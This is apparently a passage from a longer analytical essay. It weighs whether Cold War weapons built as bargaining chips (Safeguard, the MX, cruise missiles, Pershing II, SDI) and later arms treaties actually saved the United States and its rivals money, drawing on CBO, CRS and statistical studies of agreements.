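Nixon proposed the Safeguard missile defense system in March 1969. The government expected it to cost $10.3 billion, including operations, or $43.2 billion in 1996 dollars (Schwartz 1997, *Missile Defense*). Its official purpose was to protect missile silos and bomber bases, but according to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the negotiator Paul Nitze, its primary purpose was leverage in the coming SALT negotiations. Nitze lobbied Congress for the money with the help of three graduate students, including Richard Perle, later a Pentagon official under Reagan.

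In August 1969 the Senate voted on an amendment that would have funded missile-defense research but not the deployment of Safeguard. Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a tie to save the program. *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* (Woolf 2020) describes how the argument changed when opponents tried again in 1970. The administration now told Congress that it needed Safeguard as a bargaining chip. Some members answered that research money would give the negotiators enough to work with. The members who prevailed thought that without a commitment to deploy the system, the United States would have nothing to exchange for limits on Soviet defenses.

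In April 1970, the month construction began in North Dakota, American negotiators proposed limiting each side to one or two missile-defense sites, and the Soviet side immediately agreed in principle. Most of the construction therefore came after Moscow had accepted low limits. The spending may still have been necessary, since the Soviet Union might have lost interest if Congress had killed the program. Washington also wanted limits on Soviet missiles in return, and those took two more years to negotiate.

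The American proposal came partly from officials who liked missile defense. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Laird and his deputy, Packard, had concluded by late 1969 that Congress would not soon pay for twelve sites, so they wanted to limit the Soviet Union to the number that Congress would allow. They regretted the offer in the summer of 1970, when the Senate debate suggested that Congress might pay for more sites if they defended only missile fields. The Pentagon became less willing to trade the sites away, and in 1971 it insisted on four American sites for every Soviet one. The delegations argued over this for most of a year before the two governments settled on equal numbers, close to what they had discussed in April 1970.

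Nitze expected Congress to stop paying for Safeguard after a first, temporary agreement, and he worried that the United States would then have no leverage for a second one that reduced the largest Soviet missiles. By this reasoning, a government has to keep funding a bargaining chip for as long as it expects more talks, so an agreement that leaves the hard questions for later can prolong the spending.

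After the treaty, the United States spent three more years finishing the site in North Dakota. It became fully operational on October 1, 1975, according to the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1977). Early in 1976 Congress voted to close it. The House Appropriations Committee reasoned that Soviet missiles with several warheads would soon make a single site almost useless. The Army removed the interceptors and kept one radar for early warning.

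Schwartz puts the total cost of Safeguard at nearly $6 billion, or $21.5 billion in 1996 dollars, about half of the $43.2 billion expected for the full program. Giving it up therefore saved money only if there was a better than even chance that the United States would otherwise have built all of it, which is hard to believe after the 1969 tie. The original estimate was probably too low, since about half of it went on little more than one site. But even if the full program had cost twice as much, the chance would still have had to be more than about one in four.

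### The long-range cruise missile

In June 1972, within a month of the SALT signing, Laird proposed a nuclear cruise missile that submarines could fire at targets on land. A cruise missile is a small pilotless jet that flies low to avoid radar. Huisken (1980), in *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control*, found that neither Laird nor the Pentagon's research director, John Foster, had a convincing rationale for it. Laird wanted to show Moscow that the United States would match its buildup. The missile was also meant to help in negotiations. The Soviet Union had apparently refused to discuss its own naval cruise missiles, and American officials thought it would keep refusing until it faced similar weapons.

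Cruise missiles cost little at first. In 1974 Time reported a request for $125 million for them, compared with $1.3 billion for the Trident submarine. Soviet negotiators initially showed little interest, and Huisken suggests they may have taken the missile for a bluff. In May 1974 a Soviet military newspaper concluded that the American plans were "by no means just talk," and by early 1975 Moscow was clearly worried.

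By then, however, the American armed forces and their NATO allies were discovering how many uses the missile had. Huisken notes that their growing enthusiasm left American negotiators less and less room to accept limits on it. This is a general difficulty with bargaining chips, because a rival takes a weapon seriously once it believes the weapon will exist, and by then the weapon's owners often want to keep it.

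Domestic politics made a trade even harder. A secret paper on SALT options, written for President Gerald Ford's administration and now in the Ford Library, considered a compromise that might have ended the submarine missile program or forced the Pentagon to redesign it. Its drafters warned that conservatives would say the Soviet Union had gotten 300 Backfire bombers and the United States had gotten nothing.

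The Pentagon instead expanded the program. In 1976 it turned the submarine missile toward use in a European war, and in 1977 it began work on a truck-launched version. After President Carter canceled the B-1 bomber in 1977, an air-launched version for the B-52 took on much of the B-1's role. A June 1978 New York Times analysis, which Michael Krepon quotes in Arms Control Wonk's *Cruise Missiles* (2010), described the cruise missile as on its way to being the largest and most expensive weapons development in the Defense Department's history.

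Keeping the cruise missile did not necessarily raise total American military spending by the missile's full cost. Putting cruise missiles on old bombers instead of buying the 244 B-1s that the Air Force had hoped to get for $11 billion saved money, at least until Reagan revived the B-1. But the missile also created costs for both sides outside its own budget. Two American analysts estimated in 1977 that the Soviet Union would have to spend between $10 billion and $15 billion improving its air defenses. The Soviet Union also developed a long-range cruise missile and was testing an air-launched one by February 1979. The United States had saved money by cutting its air defenses in the early 1970s, and new Soviet bombers and cruise missiles gave it a reason to rebuild them.

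### The MX missile

The Air Force started advanced development of the MX in 1972 because it feared that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy Minuteman missiles in their silos. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Peacekeeper by Fits and Starts* (2019) counts more than 30 schemes for basing it, including trains, trenches and launches from aircraft. When Carter approved full-scale development in 1979, the New York Times thought he did so in return for the Air Force's support of SALT II, much as Laird had asked for Trident and the B-1 in 1972.

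Congress objected mainly to the basing plans. In December 1982 the House voted 245 to 176 against money for producing the MX missile (Miller 1983). It still approved funds for engineering and flight tests, but withheld them until the administration found a more credible way to protect the missiles. Reagan then appointed a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser. In April 1983 it recommended putting 100 MX missiles in the vulnerable Minuteman silos after all, arguing in part that the MX could be a bargaining chip to win cuts in the largest Soviet missiles.

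Reagan and his officials repeated the argument for two years. In June 1983 Kenneth Adelman, the director of the arms control agency, told senators that the United States would not scrap the MX unless the Soviet Union gave up its medium and heavy missiles, according to a press clipping in the Reagan Library (1983). Moscow was very unlikely to agree, because those missiles were the core of its force. The Federation of American Scientists mocked the MX as a "non-negotiable bargaining chip." In March 1985, a week before arms talks resumed in Geneva, Reagan asked for $1.5 billion to build 21 more MX missiles. He called the missile essential to his arms control strategy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$1.5 Billion Asked for 21 MX Missiles*.

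The Air Force estimated that the 100 missiles would cost $16.6 billion in 1982 dollars, according to *Status of the Peacekeeper (MX) Weapon System* (1984), a report by GAO, the congressional auditor. Congress then limited the number in silos to 50 until the administration found a safer basing plan. Production continued, and manufacturers had built 114 missiles by the end of 1988, according to CSIS's *LGM-118 Peacekeeper (MX)*. The administration planned to put 50 of them on trains, at an estimated cost of $7.4 billion excluding the missiles, but President George H. W. Bush canceled the plan in September 1991.

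START, which Bush had signed two months earlier, did not restrain the MX program. Bush agreed to give the missile up only in January 1993, in START II, which banned land-based missiles with several warheads. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed and the Pentagon had lost interest in the MX. START II never entered into force, but the United States still retired its last MX in September 2005. Boese explains in *United States Retires MX Missile* that American leaders no longer saw a need for it. A treaty therefore had little to do with any money saved by retiring the missile.

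How much of the MX's cost can be blamed on the talks depends on why the House refused production money in 1982. If the House would have kept refusing, the bargaining argument helped to cause billions of dollars of spending on a weapon that the United States never traded away. If members objected only to the basing plan, they might have approved the MX later without any talks, and the bargaining argument mainly sped up its approval.

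### Missiles in Europe and the INF Treaty

In 1979 NATO decided to put new American missiles in Western Europe while negotiating limits on missiles of that range. The Soviet Union had been deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach every Western European capital. The American weapons were the Pershing II ballistic missile and the ground-launched cruise missile, the truck-borne version of the missile Laird had proposed in 1972.

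The Soviet Union offered early on to stop adding SS-20s if NATO canceled its plans. In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option," under which the Soviet Union would destroy all its intermediate-range missiles and the United States would deploy none. Neither side accepted the other's terms. The first American missiles arrived in late 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. Negotiations resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader, and by mid-1987 he had essentially accepted the zero option.

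The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is the clearest case of a government building a weapon and then trading it for something it wanted. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in December 1987, and it banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The United States destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union about 1,750.

The trade came too late to save the United States most of the missiles' cost. If Moscow had accepted the zero option in 1981, the United States would have avoided the cost of deployment. By 1987 it had developed, built and shipped the missiles, so S was close to F. The treaty could still save the running costs, minus the cost of destroying the missiles and continuously monitoring one assembly plant in each country.

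But not all of the program's cost should be counted as a cost of the treaty. NATO said in 1979 that it needed new missiles even if the Soviet Union agreed to limit the SS-20, because its existing nuclear weapons had such short ranges that using them would have devastated West Germany. If NATO meant this, the United States would have bought many of the missiles without any talks, and the treaty probably produced a small net saving.

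### The Strategic Defense Initiative

Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in March 1983 as a research program to protect the whole country from Soviet missiles. He wanted to build it, but Soviet leaders wanted to stop it so badly that it became the most valuable bargaining chip the United States had.

SDI spending rose from $1.2 billion in 1984 to $3.9 billion in 1988, in 1990 dollars, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Strategic Defenses* (1989). In 1989 SDI received $3.7 billion, far more than the next largest Pentagon research program, the B-2 bomber, at $2.2 billion. Not all of this was new money. Before Reagan's speech, the Pentagon had already planned to spend about $11 billion on missile defense between 1985 and 1989, mostly to protect the MX. SDI received about $16 billion in those years, but that figure is in 1990 dollars and the $11 billion is not,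 so the true gap is somewhat smaller.

Reagan came closest to trading SDI at the Reykjavík summit in October 1986. He and Gorbachev both wanted to halve their long-range nuclear forces within five years, but Gorbachev insisted that SDI research stay in the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan refused. The Soviet Union made a START agreement conditional on limits to missile defense until September 1989. The 1991 treaty placed no limits on missile defense. The Congressional Research Service's *Ballistic Missile Defense and Offensive Arms Reductions* concludes that Moscow cared more about limiting offensive weapons than about stopping SDI, and that Washington put protecting SDI ahead of completing the treaty.

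The United States thus got the reductions it wanted without giving up SDI, so the program's whole cost stayed in the budget. In 1989 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a smaller program would cost $11 billion to $15 billion over five years, compared with $31 billion for the administration's plan. The smaller program would have stayed within the ABM Treaty, developing some defenses in case the Soviet Union built its own but deploying none. Trading away the rest of SDI would have saved $17 billion to $20 billion by 1994, and most of the $74 billion that the administration expected to spend on the first phase of deployment.

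Presidents reduced SDI's goals several times without ending the program. In 1987 the Reagan administration settled for a partial defense, Bush later sought to stop only small or accidental attacks, and after the 1991 Gulf War the emphasis moved to defending against short-range missiles. Schwartz calculates that by early 1997 the United States had spent $51 billion, in 1996 dollars, on missile defense since Reagan's speech. The later spending had causes unrelated to Reagan's talks with Moscow, such as the Iraqi missiles that American troops faced in the Gulf.

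### Do bargaining chips produce agreements?

Supporters of bargaining chips rely most on the INF Treaty. After NATO deployed its missiles, Moscow accepted terms it had refused in 1981 and destroyed about twice as many missiles as the United States. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, attributes this partly to Soviet fear that the new missiles could hit command posts in Moscow without warning. The Scowcroft Commission made a similar argument about the MX. It said it was "illusory" to expect a good agreement on land-based missiles if the United States canceled its only new one, according to *MX Will Give Us Strength in Arms-Control Talks*, a 1985 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times. In a 1983 letter to the House, now in the Reagan Library, Reagan quoted the Soviet physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov, who had written that talks would be easier if the United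 States had the MX, "albeit only potentially."

Woolf, a nuclear weapons specialist at the Congressional Research Service, thinks people who make this argument start with a successful treaty and then look back for spending that came before it. American defense spending rose 34 percent between 1981 and 1986, from $317 billion to $426 billion, but the Soviet Union walked out of the START talks in 1983, and they began to advance only in 1986, after the increases had stalled. START took nine years to negotiate, compared with four for SALT and five for the INF Treaty. The new American weapons may have slowed it down, since negotiators had to agree on limits and counting rules for each of them.

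She also argues that Gorbachev's arrival mattered at least as much as the American missiles. Before he took office, the Soviets responded to the deployments by leaving the talks. He wanted to reform the Soviet economy and lighten its military burden, which gave him his own reasons for an agreement.

The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because pressure can take years to work. The American buildup would also have made the Soviet military burden heavier, so Gorbachev's reasons depended partly on American spending. But his decision to drop the demand for limits on SDI supports Woolf, since Gorbachev got no concession on missile defense in return. Most likely, the American missiles shaped the terms of the INF Treaty, because Washington could not have offered to destroy missiles it did not have, and the change of Soviet leader explains why Moscow accepted those terms in 1987 after rejecting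 them in 1981.

The case for Safeguard is harder to judge because, as Woolf concedes, nobody can rerun the talks without it. But Soviet leaders could see how narrowly the Senate had approved the system, and they had their own reasons to doubt that missile defense was worth the money. Woolf also finds the argument for Safeguard contradictory, since the same program cannot be evidence of both an unshakable commitment to missile defense and a willingness to trade it away.

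### What the chips cost

| Weapon | Stated purpose | Money | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | Protect silos and bomber bases; leverage in SALT | Nearly $6 billion ($21.5 billion in 1996 dollars) | Treaty allowed two sites, then one; closed in 1976 |
| Long-range cruise missile | Answer the Soviet buildup; bring Soviet cruise missiles into the talks | $125 million requested in 1974, far more later | United States kept the air- and sea-launched versions |
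| MX | Replace vulnerable missiles; win cuts in heavy Soviet missiles | $16.6 billion estimated for 100 (1982 dollars) | START left it alone; given up in START II, which never took effect; retired in 2005 |
| Pershing II and ground-launched cruise missile | Reassure NATO; counter the SS-20 | Most of the program's cost, before the treaty | Destroyed under the INF Treaty |
| SDI | Defend the whole country | About $17 billion, 1984–89 (1990 dollars) | Never traded |

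The United States fully traded away only the Pershing II and ground-launched cruise missiles in Europe, though it also gave up most of the planned Safeguard missile-defense system. None of the five weapons clearly saved more American money than it cost. The missiles in Europe came closest, if NATO would have bought them anyway. Safeguard could have saved more than it cost only if Congress had supported missile defense much more than its votes suggest.

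A bargaining chip can still pay for itself if the rival's concessions spare the state other spending. The INF Treaty removed a Soviet force that NATO might otherwise have had to answer with more missiles. Officials were less hopeful about SALT II. The Ford administration's paper advised supporters not to stress how much the United States would have to spend without an agreement, because this would wrongly suggest that the total Soviet military effort had shrunk. The paper predicted that Brezhnev would assure his colleagues that the treaty would not limit the resources going to Soviet forces and would only weakly constrain how Moscow spent them.

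The cost of a bargaining chip also depends on how far the government has to develop it. By 1985 Soviet negotiators were directing most of their criticism at SDI, which was still only research. Its budget that year was $1.4 billion, slightly less than Reagan requested for 21 MX missiles. The members of Congress who wanted to fund only research on Safeguard in 1970 may have been right that a rival will bargain over a weapon that does not yet exist. But a research program stays cheap only if the government eventually gives it up, and by 1997 SDI and its successors had cost more than twice as much as Safeguard.

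## How much of the fall in defense budgets in the 1990s came from treaties?

Between November 1990 and January 1993, the United States signed three large arms treaties with Moscow, and its defense spending fell by about a quarter after inflation between 1990 and 1997. But the Cold War also ended in these years, and the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, so the timing cannot show how much the treaties contributed. The Congressional Budget Office provided better evidence during the negotiations by estimating the cuts the treaties would require separately from the cuts Congress might choose to make because the country was safer.

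### What the treaties limited

The 16 members of NATO and the six members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed the treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) on November 19, 1990. It set equal ceilings for the two alliances on five kinds of weapon between the Atlantic and the Urals. The Congressional Budget Office listed them in a 1991 update of its earlier studies:

| Weapon | Ceiling for each alliance | Cut required of NATO | Cut required of the Warsaw Pact |
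|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 3,615 (16%) | 13,191 (40%) |
| Armored combat vehicles | 30,000 | None | 12,949 (30%) |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 118 (1%) | 6,953 (26%) |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | None | 1,572 (19%) |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | None | None |

No country could hold more than about two-thirds of its alliance's ground weapons, so the Soviet Union could not take over the shares of its former allies. Each side could inspect the other's bases and watch it destroy the surplus.

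The treaty set no limit on troops. Negotiators had tentatively agreed on one early in 1990 but dropped it before the signing. Governments did not set ceilings on their own troop numbers until July 1992, in a separate agreement at Helsinki. *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert 2025) reports that the treaty also excluded navies, at NATO's insistence. Governments were therefore free to spend any savings from tanks on ships.

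START, which Bush and Gorbachev signed in July 1991, limited each country to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. But a bomber designed to fly through enemy air defenses counted as one warhead however many it carried. Under these rules the United States could keep about 10,500 strategic warheads, roughly a fifth fewer than the 12,900 it had in early 1991.

### Required cuts and chosen cuts

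In February 1990, while both treaties were still being negotiated, Reischauer (1990) presented a House subcommittee with five possible American responses, ranging from the minimum the draft treaties required to a cut of more than a quarter. The savings are long-run annual amounts compared with the 1990 budget.

| Response | Saving (billions of 1990 dollars) | Share of the Pentagon budget | Reduction in active-duty troops |
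|---|---|---|---|
| Only what the treaties required | 9 | 3% | 107,000 |
| The administration's likely plan | 26 | 9% | 251,000 |
| Large cuts, keeping skeleton divisions | 43 | 15% | 401,000 |
| Large cuts, adding part-time reserves | 43 | 15% | 491,000 |
| Large cuts in active and reserve forces | 80 | 27% | 594,000 |

To do the minimum, the United States would bring home and disband two Army divisions and two fighter wings. It would retire old nuclear weapons but buy every new one it had planned. Even the $9 billion in savings was somewhat high, because it counted all the troops leaving Europe as also leaving the military, which the draft treaty might not have required, and left out the cost of inspections.

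Small cuts save less per soldier removed than large ones. An army that loses two divisions still needs nearly all its headquarters, training schools and bases, so Reischauer counted no savings on overhead for the minimum response. The largest cut saved $19 billion a year on overhead, but only if the government closed bases. A treaty that cuts a force slightly therefore saves little, even when it removes many weapons.

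Two of the options included spending as a hedge in case relations with Moscow worsened again. One would have turned five divisions into cadres, each with about 3,000 officers and experienced sergeants instead of some 12,000 soldiers. In a war, people who had left the Army within the previous 18 months would have filled the empty places. The other would have added part-time units. Each option would have saved $37 billion a year less than the largest cut, partly because the largest cut would also have canceled new nuclear weapons.

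### How the savings from CFE disappeared

The Congressional Budget Office changed its estimate of CFE's savings several times, mostly because the number of troops in the proposals changed. In June 1989 it estimated savings of about $2 billion a year, covering pay and operating costs for the 30,000 troops who would leave. By January 1990 it had raised this to just under $3 billion, now including weapons the smaller force would not need. Bush then proposed a lower ceiling of 225,000 American troops in Europe, which meant withdrawing 80,000. The office estimated that this would save $6 billion a year.

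After negotiators dropped the troop limit, the treaty no longer guaranteed any savings. It required the United States to remove 1,898 tanks, 375 armored vehicles and 109 artillery pieces from its holdings in Europe. The Army kept large stocks of this equipment there to replace wartime losses, so it could comply by removing only stored equipment and save only the storage costs. It could also give modern tanks to its allies, who would scrap older ones in their place.

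The treaty still cost money to carry out. The 1991 update estimated verification and compliance costs at $130 million to $385 million up front, plus $25 million to $75 million a year. Much of the one-time cost was for setting up reconnaissance flights and developing better ways to monitor and destroy weapons. Because the treaty might prevent no American spending at all, its offset ratio is undefined, and it directly raised the total slightly. The average cost was less than $200 million a year, under 0.1 percent of the Pentagon's budget.

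Even that small amount might not have raised total defense spending. The Budget Enforcement Act of 1990 capped defense spending through 1993. The office pointed out that any addition for inspections would arguably have to come out of other defense programs, as the fixed-budget theory predicts.

The update estimated that larger withdrawals would save about $6 billion a year if American forces in Europe were cut to 225,000, and about $14 billion if they were cut to 100,000. The treaty neither required nor prohibited those cuts.

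### What START and START II saved

The government's choice of new weapons affected the budget more than START's limits did. The Congressional Budget Office's *Budgetary and Military Effects of the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) Treaty* (1990) compared three ways of complying, all of which would probably have left the United States with roughly as many warheads as the Soviet Union.

| Response to START | New weapons | Saving a year (billions of 1990 dollars) | Warheads likely to survive a Soviet attack that came with warning |
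|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum modernization | 50 MX missiles on trains, 500 small mobile missiles, 23 Trident submarines, 132 B-2 bombers | 3 | 7,500 |
| Cheaper, balanced force | 50 MX on trains, 250 small missiles, 20 Tridents, 66 B-2s | 8 | About 6,600 |
| Minimum modernization | Only the 17 Tridents and 15 B-2s already under contract | 12 | 5,800 |

With maximum modernization, nearly all the savings came from operating fewer weapons, and spending could rise for several years while the government bought the new ones. With minimum modernization, savings could start immediately because the expensive programs would stop. The extra $9 billion a year came from accepting an older force that would have fewer weapons left after an attack, and the United States could have done that without a treaty.

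By September 1991, even the $3 billion in estimated savings had mostly disappeared. Reischauer told the Senate that START would save at most a few hundred million dollars a year beyond the cuts the administration already planned. The treaty's additional cut was about 1,000 warheads, and his office assumed the Air Force would make it mainly by removing warheads from Minuteman missiles that stayed in service. That saves little, because a missile with one warhead needs the same silo and crew as one with three.

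START II, signed in January 1993, would have reduced each side to 3,500 warheads, but it never took effect. June O'Neill (1998), in *Estimated Budgetary Impacts of Alternative Levels of Strategic Forces*, put its savings at about $700 million a year through 2008 compared with keeping forces at START levels. Most of the savings would have come from retiring four old Trident submarines that otherwise needed new missiles, modifications and overhauls. Here again, savings depended on retiring submarines and missiles. O'Neill thought a later limit of 2,500 warheads could save $1.5 billion a year if the military retired 200 land-based missiles and 10 bombers, but little or nothing if it only reduced the number of warheads on each missile.

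### The cost of checking

In September 1990 the Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost to the United States of complying with five pending accords: CFE, START, two treaties on nuclear tests and a chemical weapons agreement. It projected a one-time cost of $0.6 billion to $3.0 billion, plus $0.2 billion to $0.7 billion a year. START accounted for more than half of the cost, partly because inspectors would watch some missile factories continuously.

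The office compared these costs with savings of at least $9.2 billion a year. Even the highest annual cost would have been only about 8 percent of that. But the savings depended almost entirely on the troop withdrawal in the draft CFE treaty and on the 1990 baseline for START. Under the signed CFE treaty and the administration's 1991 plan, the costs of checking could equal or exceed the savings.

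New spy satellites could have cost much more than inspections. Unofficial sources put the price of one imaging satellite at about $1.5 billion. The office left satellites out of its totals and doubted that the government would buy many more just to check treaties, since existing satellites already gathered much of the necessary information for other purposes.

### How far budgets fell

The administration had planned most of the American reduction by early 1991. Singer and Thomas (1991), in *Fiscal Implications of the Administration's Proposed Base Force*, described a plan to cut active Army divisions from 18 to 12, Air Force fighter wings from 24 to about 15 and active-duty troops by 21 percent. Under the plan, the 1997 defense budget would be 26 percent lower than in 1990 after inflation. A year before the plan appeared, a cut of that size had been at the far end of Reischauer's range.

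Actual spending stayed close to the plan. American defense spending fell from about $299 billion in fiscal 1990 to about $270 billion in 1997, a drop of about a quarter after inflation. Its share of national output fell from about 6 percent in 1985 to about 3 percent in 2000. Over the same period, the share fell from about 5 percent to 2.5 percent in Britain, from about 4 percent to 2.5 percent in France, and from about 3 percent to 1.5 percent in Germany. Because these economies were growing, real spending fell proportionally less than the shares did.

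Russia cut far more. Its budgets are hard to compare with Soviet ones, which hid most military spending, but by most estimates Russia spent less than a fifth as much in the late 1990s as the Soviet Union had a decade earlier.

### Dividing the American fall

The planned cut of 26 percent was worth about $76 billion a year in 1990 dollars. The share due to treaties depends on how much of the change in American plans they get credit for:

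| What the treaties get credit for | Saving (billions of dollars a year) | Share of the planned cut |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the signed treaties required | Less than 1 | 1% or less |
| The minimum response that Reischauer described in February 1990 | 9 | 12% |
| The troop withdrawal in the draft CFE treaty, plus all the cuts in nuclear plans between January 1990 and early 1991 | 13 | 17% |
| The same nuclear cuts, plus the larger Army and Air Force cuts that the defense secretary linked to CFE | 23 | 30% |

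These shares are rough because the estimates use prices from different years. The $7 billion in nuclear savings is also measured against an earlier plan rather than 1990 spending, which probably makes the last two rows too high.

The first row understates the treaties' contribution because it excludes decisions that officials made in expectation of them. The third row overstates it because the administration also cut its nuclear plans to reduce the deficit. A fair estimate of the treaties' direct contribution is between the two, probably under a tenth of the fall.

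The reduced threat explains more of the fall than treaties do. Singer and Thomas wrote that the Pentagon designed its smaller force after reviewing how far the Cold War's end had changed politics in the Soviet bloc. Budget pressure also mattered because, starting in 1994, the Budget Enforcement Act made defense compete with domestic programs for money. If Congress protected domestic spending, defense would have to shrink by at least another $24 billion in 1995.

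Some of the fall was only postponed spending. After the buildup of the 1980s, the services could put off buying replacements for a few years. Singer and Thomas estimated that by the mid-2000s, modernizing the smaller force would cost $20 billion to $65 billion a year more than the plan for 1997 allowed. Spending that was only postponed shouldn't be counted as savings from a treaty or from the end of the Cold War.

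Nuclear spending shows the same pattern. In 1991 the Congressional Budget Office expected nuclear forces, including missile defenses and the cleanup of weapons plants, to cost about $50 billion a year for 15 years. O'Neill's figures for 1998 total about $31 billion for roughly the same activities, without adjusting for inflation. Treaties required little of that difference. In January 1992, a month after the Soviet Union dissolved, Bush canceled the small mobile missile and stopped the B-2 at 20 aircraft, and he presented both as steps the United States was taking on its own. The 1991 estimate also included more than $5 billion a year for a nationwide missile defense that the government never built. In 1998 the government was spending only $2 billion on modernizing its nuclear forces, half the annual amount O'Neill thought they would need in the long run.

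### Europe and Russia

The treaties explain even less of the fall in Western Europe. The CFE treaty required NATO as a whole to give up 16 percent of its tanks and almost nothing else, and it would have let the alliance add aircraft. It did not require Britain, France or Germany to disband any units.

CFE required much more of Moscow, but Soviet cuts had begun without it. In December 1988, before the CFE talks opened, Gorbachev announced unilateral reductions that the Congressional Budget Office thought could lower the capability of Soviet ground forces by as much as 25 percent. By 1991 Eastern European governments were asking all Soviet troops to leave. The Soviet Union also avoided some of the treaty's cuts. Before signing, it moved large numbers of weapons east of the Urals, where the ceilings did not apply, and it then declared three army divisions part of the navy.

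The Soviet breakup and Russia's economic collapse account for most of the Russian fall. Russia had produced roughly 60 percent of Soviet output, and its economy then shrank by about 40 percent during the 1990s. If Russia had kept spending the same share of its output on the military as the Soviet Union had, its budget would have dropped to about 36 percent of the Soviet level (0.6 × 0.6), a fall of 64 percent. The treaties can have contributed only to the rest of the fall, which the bankrupt state's other needs and the end of the confrontation with NATO may also help explain.

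Shrinking budgets may also have helped bring about the treaties. In a study with the defense scholar Jordan Becker, included in the same work, Lippert examined 29 European agreements on conventional forces between 1919 and 2015. The stronger side usually kept its advantage. It gave some of it up in five of the nine cases where Lippert and Becker judged it to be short of money, but in only two of the other 20. CFE is one of the five. For decades Moscow had insisted that both alliances cut by equal amounts, which would have preserved its lead, and it accepted equal ceilings only when it could no longer afford to compete.

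The sample is small, and coding whether a government felt short of money in 1922 or 1990 means interpreting its statements. One of the five cases was a buffer zone on the Finnish border, which had little to do with budgets. But the pattern fits the Washington naval treaty of 1922 as well as CFE. If governments tend to accept deep limits when they are already running out of money, much of the fall in spending after a treaty would have happened without it.

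### Did the treaties make larger cuts safe?

Supporters of arms control can reply that this accounting leaves out the treaties' main contribution, which was to make it safe for governments to cut further than the treaties required. Lippert makes a similar argument, adding that a state that wants to save money may need a negotiated agreement to do so at home.

In 1990, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney said that the United States could eventually give up five Army divisions and five fighter wings if the CFE treaty was signed and ratified and the political changes in Europe were not reversed. This would have saved up to $16 billion a year, compared with $6 billion for the withdrawal the draft treaty required. *Some Reasonable and Decent Fences*, James Woolsey's statement as chief American negotiator, described the treaty as a set of fences that would slow any country that later turned aggressive,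 "not perfect fences, but useful ones."

The Congressional Budget Office's scores for ground forces in central Europe, which combined the number and quality of weapons, support the argument. In 1988 the Warsaw Pact's score was about 1.5 times NATO's. By early 1991 unilateral cuts and the breakup of the Pact had left the Soviet Union alone roughly equal to NATO. The CFE treaty would lower the Soviet score to 0.6 of NATO's. On this measure, the treaty would improve NATO's position about as much as the political changes had.

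That margin gave NATO room for deeper cuts. If the United States kept only 100,000 troops in Europe and its allies made similar reductions, the Soviet score would rise to just 0.8 of NATO's. Without CFE, the same reductions would have left the Soviet Union with an advantage of about 1.3 to 1. NATO might well have hesitated to accept that disadvantage to save $14 billion a year.

But the administration did not wait for ratification before proposing cuts. In early 1991, while it was refusing to send CFE to the Senate until Moscow withdrew its claim about the three naval divisions, it sent Congress a plan to eliminate six active Army divisions. Cheney's figure the year before had been five, including reserve divisions. The treaty could still have influenced the plan, since officials may have expected the dispute to end soon.

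How much the treaty's limits mattered also depended on whether the Soviet Union could have rebuilt its lead without them. In 1990 it was reasonable to fear that it could, and the treaty probably made it easier to plan for a smaller army. After 1991 Russia could barely pay its troops, and NATO governments would have had little reason to keep their old budgets even without a treaty.

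## What do statistical studies of many agreements show?

Military spending tends to stay lower for about three years after an arms-control agreement and then rise again, according to the political scientist Vally Koubi, who did the main statistical work on the question. Her studies go back to 1816, so neither the Washington treaty nor the end of the Cold War dominates them. She also found that spending tends to slow before states sign, so it is unclear how much of the later restraint the agreements caused.

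### Koubi's two studies

Koubi's doctoral thesis at the University of Rochester, *Arms control agreements*, covers treaties from 1816 to 1987 and sorts them by purpose. "Peace" treaties limit the amount or quality of weapons, as the Washington treaty did. "War" treaties set humanitarian rules for fighting, as the Geneva Conventions do, without limiting what a state can buy. For each type, she compared military spending and serious interstate disputes before and after the treaties.

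Spending was lower around peace treaties than around war treaties. It was also falling shortly before a peace treaty and rising shortly before a war treaty. Both types seemed to restrain spending for three years after signing, but then states resumed their buildups.

Koubi's *Military Buildups and Arms-Control Agreements* (1994) extended the period to 1992. States tended to agree on arms limits when a buildup was already slowing, though spending might still be rising. Spending did not stay lower beyond the short run, but international conflict became significantly less frequent after agreements.

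The war treaties serve as a rough placebo test. A convention on the treatment of prisoners doesn't limit weapons purchases, yet spending was restrained for three years after those treaties too, so something other than arms limits must explain at least part of the pattern. Spending that has risen steeply, perhaps because of a war, often falls back with or without a treaty. This explanation fits the peace treaties less well, because they came when spending was already low, so the limits may have had some effect there.

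The three-year duration is also odd for a treaty effect. Cancelling a warship saves money gradually, so savings should grow for some time after signing. Cutting troops saves money sooner, but the Washington, SALT and START agreements limited weapons, not troops.

American spending after the 1972 SALT agreements matches Koubi's pattern almost exactly, falling until 1975 and then rising, but the end of the Vietnam War explains most of that. Japan's spending on naval equipment doesn't match the pattern at all, because it stayed low for nine years after the Washington treaty. An average across many agreements can therefore combine some that held spending down for nearly a decade with others that had no effect on it.

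The finding on conflict is hard to interpret for the same reason. In the thesis, disputes were less common both before and after peace treaties. The 1994 article is stronger evidence because it found that conflict decreased after agreements, but relations that were already improving could have caused that decrease.

### When and why states sign

If states sign a treaty when they already plan to spend less, comparing signers with non-signers overstates how much the treaty cut spending. Suppose 20 states consider a treaty that has no effect on military spending. Ten of them intend to cut spending by 8 percent, and eight of those sign. The other ten intend to raise it by 4 percent, and two of those sign. Spending falls by an average of 5.6 percent among signers and rises by 1.6 percent among non-signers, so the treaty seems to have lowered spending by 7.2 percentage points.

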